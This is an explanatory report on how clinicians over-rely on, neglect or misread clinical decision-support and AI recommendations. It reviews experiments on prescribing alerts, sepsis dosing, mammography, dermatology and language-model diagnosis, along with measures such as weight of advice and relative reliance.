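# Misuse of clinical decision-support recommendations: how it happens, what harm it does, and how it is detected and limited

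## What is a clinical recommender, and what counts as misusing one?

A clinical recommender is software that gives a health professional a suggestion, an alert or a risk score about a particular patient. The professional then decides what to do. Recommenders are one kind of clinical decision support, which also includes tools that are the same for every patient, such as standard order forms. Some recommenders use fixed rules that doctors and pharmacists wrote. Others use statistical models trained on past cases, and the newest use large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

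Misuse of a recommender is any use that the evidence for the tool or its stated purpose does not justify. Most of it is unintended, as when a tired doctor accepts a wrong dose or dismisses a correct warning along with twenty irrelevant ones.

### The main kinds

Drug-interaction alerts are among the most common clinical recommendations. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares it with the patient's other medicines and conditions and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. A doctor who orders the antibiotic clarithromycin for a patient already taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, should see a warning, because the antibiotic can raise simvastatin to toxic levels.

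Risk scores estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition, often sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes a model inside the electronic health record that triggered sepsis alerts. The model's evaluators tracked mortality and how often staff acted on an alert and started the treatment protocol.

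Order and treatment recommenders propose the action itself. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for written patient scenarios. Seeing an AI-suggested dose shifted the fluid they prescribed by 90 ml an hour on average.

Image-reading aids return a finding or a score for a scan or photograph. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 223 dermatologists pictures of skin lesions. Each dermatologist rated a lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the aid's rating on the same scale, and could then revise their own.

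Assistants built on large language models take questions in ordinary language and reply in paragraphs. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, German general-practice trainees described using these assistants as support. Some thought the fluent, plausible wording was itself a source of bias.

Research covers these kinds unevenly. Strong and colleagues classed 88 of their 140 studies as diagnostic interpretation, much of it image reading, compared with 26 on treatment decisions and 20 on screening and triage. Clinicians' use may also be shifting toward diagnosis. *AI and clinicians growing together*, a 2025 survey, found more emphasis on diagnosis and investigation, whereas a 2020 survey had found mostly drug dosing and risk estimation. The two surveys sampled different people, so they are at best weak evidence of a shift.

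### From patient data to decision

A user can go wrong at several points when handling a single prescribing alert. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system and had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each work through nine patient cases.

The student reads a short history and a list of medicines, then enters each prescription. Mistakes can occur at this step, before the software produces anything. Of the 1,049 prescribing errors in the experiment, 314 were unrelated to the alerts, and most of those were copying slips. If the student mistypes a dose, the software checks the mistyped dose. Similarly, if a real hospital hasn't updated a patient's allergy list, the software checks prescriptions against the old list.

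The software then compares the entry with its rules, and the user may misunderstand what those rules cover. Lyell and colleagues did not tell the students which types of error the system looked for. A doctor who believes that a system checks kidney function, when it checks only pairs of drugs, will take the absence of an alert to mean that kidney function poses no problem. Users can also misuse a tool at this stage by running it on the wrong type of patient. Regulators use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use outside the intended purpose that a developer could have predicted.

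The screen comes next. In the experiment, an alert opened with a generic warning before giving the details, and a hurried reader may take in only the warning. Risk scores are easier to misread, because a number between 0 and 1 looks like a probability even when it isn't one.

The user can then check the advice. The alert linked to the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference, and the students had been told to believe the handbook wherever the two disagreed. Users can easily skip this step, and checking doesn't always help. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

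Finally, the student either removes the medicine or overrides the alert with a reason and prescribes it. Either choice can be a mistake, so an override rate means little until someone has judged the alerts themselves. Other recommenders allow more than two responses. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulates psychologists working with a model that grades depression, and lets the psychologist accept the grade, raise it, lower it or defer the decision.

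### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual terms for these failures predate clinical AI and come from research on automation in general. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" narrowly to mean over-reliance, in which people depend on the automation too much, stop monitoring it properly, and let it bias their decisions. They used "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing automation, and attributed much of it to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. An example would be a hospital that switches on every alert in a purchased drug database and leaves its doctors to click through them. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

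Here "misuse" has a broader meaning that covers over-reliance, neglect of sound advice, misreading an output, and using a tool outside its purpose. The drawback is that this groups behaviour a clinician could easily have avoided with behaviour that the hospital's set-up made almost inevitable. The broader meaning is still useful because reducing one failure can increase another. Training that makes doctors more suspicious of alerts, for example, may reduce over-reliance but increase neglect, and anyone who measures only over-reliance would judge the training a success.

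A software fault is different from misuse. If a drug database lists the wrong maximum dose, the error is in the product, and a doctor who catches it has not misused the database. But harm often requires both a fault and misuse. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes a usually reliable model that is given a case unlike its training data and wrongly reports a low risk of cancer with high confidence. After seeing this result, a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. The wrong result is a fault in the tool, and the clinician's failure to question it may be misuse.

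Misuse can also be malicious, as when a doctor enters invented symptoms so that the software will recommend an opioid for resale. A clearer display will not prevent this, because the doctor wants the wrong result. Deliberate misuse is not always malicious, however. A doctor may knowingly use a score meant for adults for a fifteen-year-old because nothing better is available.

### Accepted or rejected, right or wrong

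The simplest way to sort reliance is by whether the advice was right and whether the clinician took it. The numbers in this table come from an invented set of 20 chest X-rays. For each one, a doctor decides whether the patient has pneumonia, and an aid gives its own yes-or-no answer.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Sound acceptance (13) | Under-reliance (2) |
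| Advice wrong | Over-reliance (2) | Sound rejection (3) |

Many researchers call the two sound cells "appropriate reliance". *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition of a term that the literature has not defined well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, about ten of which sorted cases this way.

The table leaves out what the doctor thought beforehand. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that agreement with correct advice may mean that the person recognised it as correct, or only that both had reached the same answer. The same applies to wrong advice. A doctor whom the aid talked out of a correct diagnosis and a doctor who was going to be wrong anyway land in the same cell. So Schemmer and colleagues ask for a first judgement, then show the advice, then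 ask for a final judgement. For the invented X-rays that gives:

| First reading | Advice | Final reading | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |

Relative AI reliance measures how often the clinician switched to the right answer when their first reading was wrong and the advice was right. Here the clinician switched in three of five such cases, or 60%. Relative self-reliance measures how often the clinician kept their first reading when it was right and the advice was wrong, which happened here in three of four cases, or 75%. Both measures exclude the other 11 cases, because when the first reading and the advice agree, nobody can tell which one the clinician relied on.

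Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both necessary measures because one can change without the other. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 lay people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. Adding explanations to the advice raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%.

The first judgement makes a large difference with real clinicians too. Küper and colleagues rigged their aid to be wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions, which gave 1,115 decisions with wrong advice across all the dermatologists. In 625 of them, or 56%, the final answer was wrong. Read through the two-by-two table, that looks like over-reliance on a grand scale. But 543 of the 625 had been wrong before the dermatologist saw any advice. Of the 569 that began right, the dermatologists kept 487, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%, and lost 82. Their relative AI reliance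 was only 10%: they corrected 139 of the 1,384 first answers that were wrong when the aid was right. (Küper and colleagues scored any mark between 41 and 60 as wrong, so some of these "wrong" answers were really undecided ones.)

When the dermatologist and the aid disagreed under this scoring, the dermatologist deferred to correct advice 10% of the time and to wrong advice 14% of the time, so by this measure the dermatologists were not distinguishing good advice from bad.

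Papers use different labels for the same behavior. Küper and colleagues follow a scheme in which switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "beneficial overreliance". Raees and Papangelis compare three schemes, including this one, and in the other two the same switch is "appropriate reliance" and "correct AI reliance". In this report, over-reliance means following wrong advice when checking would have shown the error.

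### Errors of commission and omission

The absence of an alert can also mislead, so describing the misuse of alerts requires two more terms. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, and an omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Both are typical results of automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, predicts a commission error in which a doctor follows a chatbot's advice and starts HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

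Suppose a doctor enters 12 prescriptions, four of which are dangerous. The system flags three of the dangerous ones and two safe ones. The doctor cancels the three flagged dangerous prescriptions and one of the flagged safe ones, but lets the unflagged dangerous one through. Cancelling the safe prescription is a commission error, the only one out of two chances. Missing the unflagged dangerous prescription may be an omission error, and there was one chance to make it.

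This is only a "possible" case because the doctor might have missed the fourth danger with no software at all. Lyell and colleagues therefore included scenarios in which the system gave no alerts and the students knew this. Students missed the dangerous prescription in 49% of those scenarios, compared with 78% when the system was running but failed to flag the danger. Only the difference, about 29 percentage points, can count as the effect of the silent system. The effect of false alerts is much clearer, since students left out a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios with a false alert and in 7% without the software.

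### Weight of advice

Doses and probabilities have no simple "accept" or "reject", so researchers measure how far the clinician moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates that a patient has a 40% chance of surviving two weeks, and an algorithm estimates 80%. If the doctor settles on 50%, they have moved 10 of the 40 points toward the algorithm's estimate, so the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the doctor stayed at 40%, 1 if they adopted 80%, and −0.25 if they moved away to 30%.

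The measure fails when a doctor's first estimate is too close to the advice. A doctor who starts at 78% and ends at 84% after advice of 80% scores 3, and one who starts at exactly 80% has no score because the formula divides by zero. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) capped scores at 1 and dropped the cases where the first estimate equalled the advice. Its 283 palliative-care clinicians gave an average weight of 0.44 to estimates labelled as an algorithm's and 0.31 to the same estimates labelled as a colleague's.

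Neither number measures misuse. The weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice was good, and an average of 0.44 could come from everyone moving a little under halfway or from 44% of people adopting the advice and the rest ignoring it. To judge reliance, a study also needs a reference answer. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose an insulin dose unaided, again after seeing the software's dose, and again after seeing its explanation. The researchers compared each choice with the dose that a panel of three specialists recommended.

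### Why a wrong outcome does not prove misuse

A bad result shows only that the decision was wrong, even when there is a reference answer and a first judgement to compare it with. Whether the user misused the recommender depends on what they could have known and checked at the time.

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person can learn, from random errors, which don't. An aid that mistakes ink marks for melanoma, for example, makes a systematic error. If all of a tool's errors were random and it was right more often than its user, the user's best policy would be to follow it every time, including when it was wrong. If such a tool were right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor in 80, this policy would lead to ten wrong decisions, but none of them would involve misuse. It would be misuse to overrule the tool on a hunch, even if the hunch turned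 out to be right.

Real cases fall somewhere in between. Küper and colleagues told dermatologists that a diagnostic aid was about 80% accurate. They had chosen which lesions it would get wrong without regard to difficulty, so its errors had no pattern to learn. A dermatologist who always followed the aid would have scored 79%, but the actual average with the aid was 65%. The dermatologists could also see a picture of each lesion, however, so one who was sure of a diagnosis had some grounds for keeping it. It would be harsh to call all 1,245 rejections of correct advice misuse, although overall the dermatologists' caution lowered their accuracy.

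The students in the prescribing experiment had less excuse. They knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, had been told to double-check them, and could open the handbook with a click. Leaving out a safe medicine under those conditions is clearly over-reliance. But they also had the handbook when the software was off and still missed half of the dangerous prescriptions, so people with their training cannot always carry out an available check well. Time is also limited on a ward. Some of the German trainees said they were more likely to accept a chatbot's suggestion without enough cross-checking when they had no colleague at hand to ask. Looking up a fabricated reference takes a minute, and whether a doctor with a full waiting room should have done so depends on what a wrong answer would have done to the patient.

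## How often do clinicians follow wrong recommendations, and why?

Experiments differ widely on how often clinicians follow wrong recommendations. In a simulated intensive-care unit, doctors let through about one unsafe recommendation in six. Inexperienced radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion beside a mammogram gave the wrong rating four times in five. The gap is partly due to real differences between tasks, errors and people, and partly due to what each team of researchers chose as its comparison.

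### Compared with what?

The most direct test with a chatbot is a randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using ordinary reference sources, and could also choose to open recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

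Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group an answer came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot, so the loss among those who read the errors was probably larger than the average difference.

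Both groups had ChatGPT, however, so the 14-point difference shows the effect of planted errors relative to sound AI advice, not relative to having no AI at all. If these physicians would have scored 75% on their own, good advice raised their scores by about ten points and bad advice left them roughly where they started. If they would have scored 85%, bad advice caused the whole difference. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities. A notice for a seminar by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, wrongly describes the drop as "relative to unassisted physicians".

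The trial also doesn't show whether the training helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The training did not make these physicians immune, but it may have made them less vulnerable.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the Qazi trial that the chatbot's errors made physicians do worse much as any inaccurate information would. Sánchez describes an experiment that gives this some support. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent. However, the palliative-care clinicians whom Bruun and colleagues studied moved further toward an estimate when they believed an algorithm had made it. So the source of advice can matter, but the Qazi trial can't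 show a bias specific to automation because it had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to the missing comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant listened and produced a running list of possible diagnoses. Whether the doctor saw the list was random, and the assistant kept producing it when it was hidden. The researchers could therefore count how often a doctor made the same mistake as the assistant without having seen its list.

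When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. More than two-thirds of the matching wrong diagnoses would therefore probably have occurred anyway, but without the comparison group, all of them would have looked like over-reliance. The 17-point difference is itself uncertain, because the study was small and the difference was not statistically significant (P = .09). Across all consultations, access to the assistant raised the share in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis among up to three, from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

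### Experience, obvious errors and a first decision

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

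Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers did little better, at 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Here too, the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than unaided reading, and the readers might have misjudged some of the mammograms without any suggestion.

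*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reported a much more reassuring result. The researchers put 38 London doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor. The doctor then saw a recommended dose, prescribed again, and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, and the researchers had written all of them, as in the mammography study.

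The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. Festor and colleagues also give a figure of 92%, which includes cases where a doctor did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. This assumes that the senior doctor would have caught the error and that every request for help was a response to the unsafe dose, although the doctors had asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation. The 83% figure is more reliable, but the same doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so they probably stopped some of the unsafe ones out of general caution rather than because they recognised the danger.

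The errors in this simulation were also obvious. One unsafe recommendation was to give a large increase in vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues defined "unsafe" as an extreme overdose or underdose, partly because nobody knows the ideal dose for a given patient with sepsis, and they acknowledge that this definition may have inflated the stopping rate. An intensive-care doctor can reject such a dose at a glance, but a wrong BI-RADS category for a faint shadow on a mammogram is harder to notice and can only be checked by rereading the image.

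Expertise clearly affects how often clinicians follow wrong recommendations, but the evidence is uneven. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians real case notes on children and, for half of the cases, software that underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees got none of the diagnoses right, while clinicians who had finished their training got two-thirds right. When it was right, trainees got 69% right and the fully trained clinicians 56%. This is consistent with trainees mostly following the software, although the figures for wrong advice come from a handful of decisions. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* similarly concludes from studies of medical imaging that junior doctors gain the most from correct alerts and lose the most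 from incorrect ones.

In the intensive-care simulation, junior doctors stopped about as many unsafe recommendations as senior doctors did (79% against 83%), but they asked for a second opinion more often (70% of the time against 28%). Counting those requests, Festor and colleagues found that the juniors either stopped the unsafe dose or referred it to a senior colleague in 94% of cases, a protection that hospitals can only match if juniors have someone to ask.

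Nurses showed much less resistance in a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026). The study recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%).

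Those figures include 50 decisions that the researchers counted as rejections because participants ran out of time in one of the two sets of cases, which had a 45-second limit. Without those decisions, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the right ones. Nobody checked that the participants were nurses and physicians, and nurses don't ordinarily diagnose such cases unaided. The result is best taken as evidence of what happens when people judge advice they may not have the training to check.

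The format may also have contributed. Choudhury and colleagues showed the case and the recommendation on the same screen, so participants never had to produce their own answer. The intensive-care doctors had already committed to a dose, and the dermatologists in the skin-lesion experiment by Küper and colleagues had already committed to an answer. The dermatologists kept most of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Doctors who record an answer first can see at once when the recommendation differs from it, but otherwise they may never realize that they would have disagreed.

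Answering first does not guarantee that a physician will resist wrong advice, though. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions, seeing a language model's answer with its sources after each first answer and then answering again. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Whether physicians decide before or after seeing the advice may also matter less to overall performance than one might expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether physicians used it as a first or a second opinion. That result is an average over good and bad advice, however, and any benefit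 of deciding first should appear when the advice is bad.

All these experiments took place away from patients, and evidence from real care is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the error led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

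Radiologists reading emergency head scans did far better in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, where they could see the software's results, as they would in routine work. The software missed 45 brain haemorrhages and the radiologists missed 12, so they must have caught at least 33 that it missed. The software also raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists made only four false-positive diagnoses, so they must have dismissed at least 289 of those alarms. Conditions were close to ideal for catching errors, because the radiologists were specialists who could read the scans themselves and were plainly better at the task than the software. General practitioners and junior doctors, however, may well use software that is better at the task than they are.

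### Why a wrong suggestion persuades

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a figure one has already seen. The intensive-care simulation suggests that doctors can reject a recommendation and still move toward it, so a study that counts only accepted and rejected recommendations can miss part of their influence. After an unsafe recommendation, the doctors' own vasopressor prescriptions moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. This was partly because the unsafe doses were further from the doctors' initial prescriptions, which left more room to move. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice in the weight of advice, a measure that allows for that distance. The doctors who moved the most were often those who also asked for senior help, which is somewhat reassuring.

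A second reason clinicians follow wrong recommendations is that doing so saves effort. *Black Box Warning* recounts how the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argued from work on aviation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias.

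In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for a shorter time. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues produced the same kind of omission error, but here the eye-tracking also shows that it happens because readers give less attention to the places that the software leaves unmarked. Unlike most experiments in this field, the study included an unaided comparison, but it had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately stocked the case set with AI errors.

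Festor and colleagues also successfully tracked the eye movements of 19 of their 38 doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 960 fixations against 700 for a safe one. They did not look more often at the explanations on that screen, or at the patient's chart, monitor or body. They noticed that something was odd, then decided what to do without going back to the evidence. They had just examined the patient, so they may not have needed to. When an error is less obvious, though, going back to the chart may be the only way to find out what is wrong.

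Clinicians are less likely to check a recommendation that sounds plausible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to automated advice when it is harder to verify independently. A wrong but sensible-sounding diagnosis is hard to verify because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Many people suspect that the fluent prose of language models makes this problem worse. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The nearest evidence comes from Chanda and colleagues, in whose study physicians mostly abandoned right answers when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one.

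Doubt doesn't always lead clinicians to reject a recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted each recommendation, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. Before participants received any feedback on the case, they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones. On average they sensed a difference but still accepted half of the wrong advice. Asking clinicians whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out how they use it, although Choudhury and colleagues note that these results don't prove that any individual recognised an error and accepted it anyway.

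Clinicians would probably mention workload first as the reason they follow wrong recommendations. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance to limited attention. In their account, people who are busy with other things skip the independent check, and they skip it more often as their mental load increases. This is plausible, but recent clinical experiments only partly support it.

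In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they changed a right judgement to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Time pressure didn't change that rate, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. In the nurse study, Choudhury and colleagues found almost equal acceptance of wrong advice with the 45-second limit and without it, 50.5% and 49.5%, but the two groups saw different cases. These figures aren't comparable with the 7%, which is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. None of the participants in either study had other patients to care for at the same time, and a short deadline may not reproduce that pressure well.

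Other people can add to the pressure. In one unsafe case for each doctor, the "nurse" in the simulated ward made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe dose they had meant to stop. On a real ward, a doctor may also worry about being sued for ignoring the software.

### Failing to learn from outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used two online experiments to test whether clinicians who see enough patients will discover that a tool is wrong, with discouraging results.

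In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years in practice were asked to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, in random order. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

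The labels meant nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20% recovered if they didn't. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). Vinas and colleagues defined the right answer as the difference between the two recovery rates:

effectiveness = 70 − 20 = 50

This was the same for both groups. The physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

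The second of those ratings is almost exactly right. The mistake was in the rating for the group where the AI had predicted good results, and the physicians' own choices help to explain it. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the rest, or about 27 of 30 patients in one group and 17 of 30 in the other. Given the recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. A physician who only noticed who got better would have seen the result the AI predicted, but it came about because physicians had followed the prediction and treated more of the first group. They also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug.

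In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0 for both groups. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

This result is harder to excuse because the physicians' choices could no longer make one group do better than the other. About 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group regardless. The physicians also had plenty of evidence that the drug did nothing, since the average physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. Vinas and colleagues call the result an illusion of causality, in which people who often give a treatment and often see patients recover conclude that the treatment causes the recovery.

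The drug's true effectiveness fell from 50 in the first experiment to 0 in the second, but the ratings barely changed. The higher rating went from 69.5 to 67.6, and the lower from 51 to 47.2. Both of the higher ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians seem to have given that percentage as their answer without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. This can't explain the gap of about 20 points between the groups, because treated patients with the "low sensitivity" label also recovered 70% of the time. The label must have affected the ratings in some other way, perhaps simply by shaping what the physicians expected.

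This is probably not a bias toward AI specifically, and a label from any apparently competent source might have had the same effect. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study with ordinary internet users, in which the instructions did not present the classification as the work of an AI. That fits the argument by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

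Vinas and colleagues offer a reasonable defence of the physicians. The disease and the drug were fictitious, so medical knowledge was no help. Nobody had told the participants whether the AI had been validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. It was therefore sensible to defer to the label at the start. But these reasons justify the decision to treat better than they justify the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing contrary evidence from 60 patients. In real practice, doctors know something about the disease, which helps, but outcomes may take months to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment.

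More explicit feedback didn't clearly help in the nurse study. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points accordingly. The first wrong recommendation came fifth, after four right ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. The acceptance rate across all eleven wrong recommendations was 50%. This doesn't show that participants got worse, because the later cases may have been harder to judge, but there is no sign that they got better at rejecting wrong recommendations. By contrast, Strong and colleagues' review includes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was still performing within its expected range.

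### Do the results apply to systems that rarely err?

Most of these researchers made their systems err far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The table shows how often the advice was wrong and what happened when it was. The last column mixes different measures, so its figures are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Own answer first? | Result when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
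| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 cases, planted | No | Accepted 50% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases, planted | No | Reasoning score 14 points lower than with sound advice |
| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 cases, planted | Yes | Failed to stop 17% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 cases, planted | No | Rated 55% to 80% wrongly, depending on experience |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 cases, planted | Yes | Lost 14% of right first answers |
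| Chanda and colleagues | About 1 in 8 decisions, the model's own errors | Yes | Lost 35% of right first answers |

A tool that is nearly always right would probably get less scrutiny, since frequent errors should make people wary. Choudhury and colleagues cite an experiment by Kahr and colleagues in which people reported more trust and reliance when advice came from a more accurate model. The last two rows of the table fit this, since the physicians who saw the fewest errors abandoned more of their correct answers. But one group viewed pictures of skin lesions with only a score beside them, while the other read text with citations, so the error rate is only one of many possible reasons for the difference. None of the six experiments varied only the error rate, and none had an error rate near one in a hundred.

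The age of the models matters less than it seems. ChatGPT-4o is several generations old, but Qazi and colleagues wrote the errors in their trial themselves, so they measured how physicians respond to a confident mistake. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 with 72 physicians and again planted errors in three of the six cases, so the change of model didn't affect the error rate that physicians faced. There is little reason to think that people have become better at rejecting plausible errors since 2023.

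Planted errors also differ from natural ones because an experimenter can attach a wrong answer to any case, including an easy one, whereas a real model tends to fail on cases that are hard for everybody. The figures from Chanda and colleagues allow a rough check. The physicians' own first answers were wrong in 171 of 644 decisions (27%) when the model was right, and in 44 of 92 (48%) when it was wrong. Since physicians were often already wrong when the model was, planted errors will tend to exaggerate how often a tool turns a correct decision into a wrong one. They also hide the fact that clinicians are least able to catch mistakes on the cases where a real model makes them.

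More accurate models should still reduce the total harm, even if physicians stop checking their advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%). They abandoned six more right answers when the model was also right, so physicians sometimes drop a right answer without being misled. A model that was wrong in 1% of cases could mislead physicians in at most 1% of decisions, even if they always followed it. The newer GPT-5 was right about 93% of the time on the same kind of question, so models of that generation had not yet reached that accuracy.

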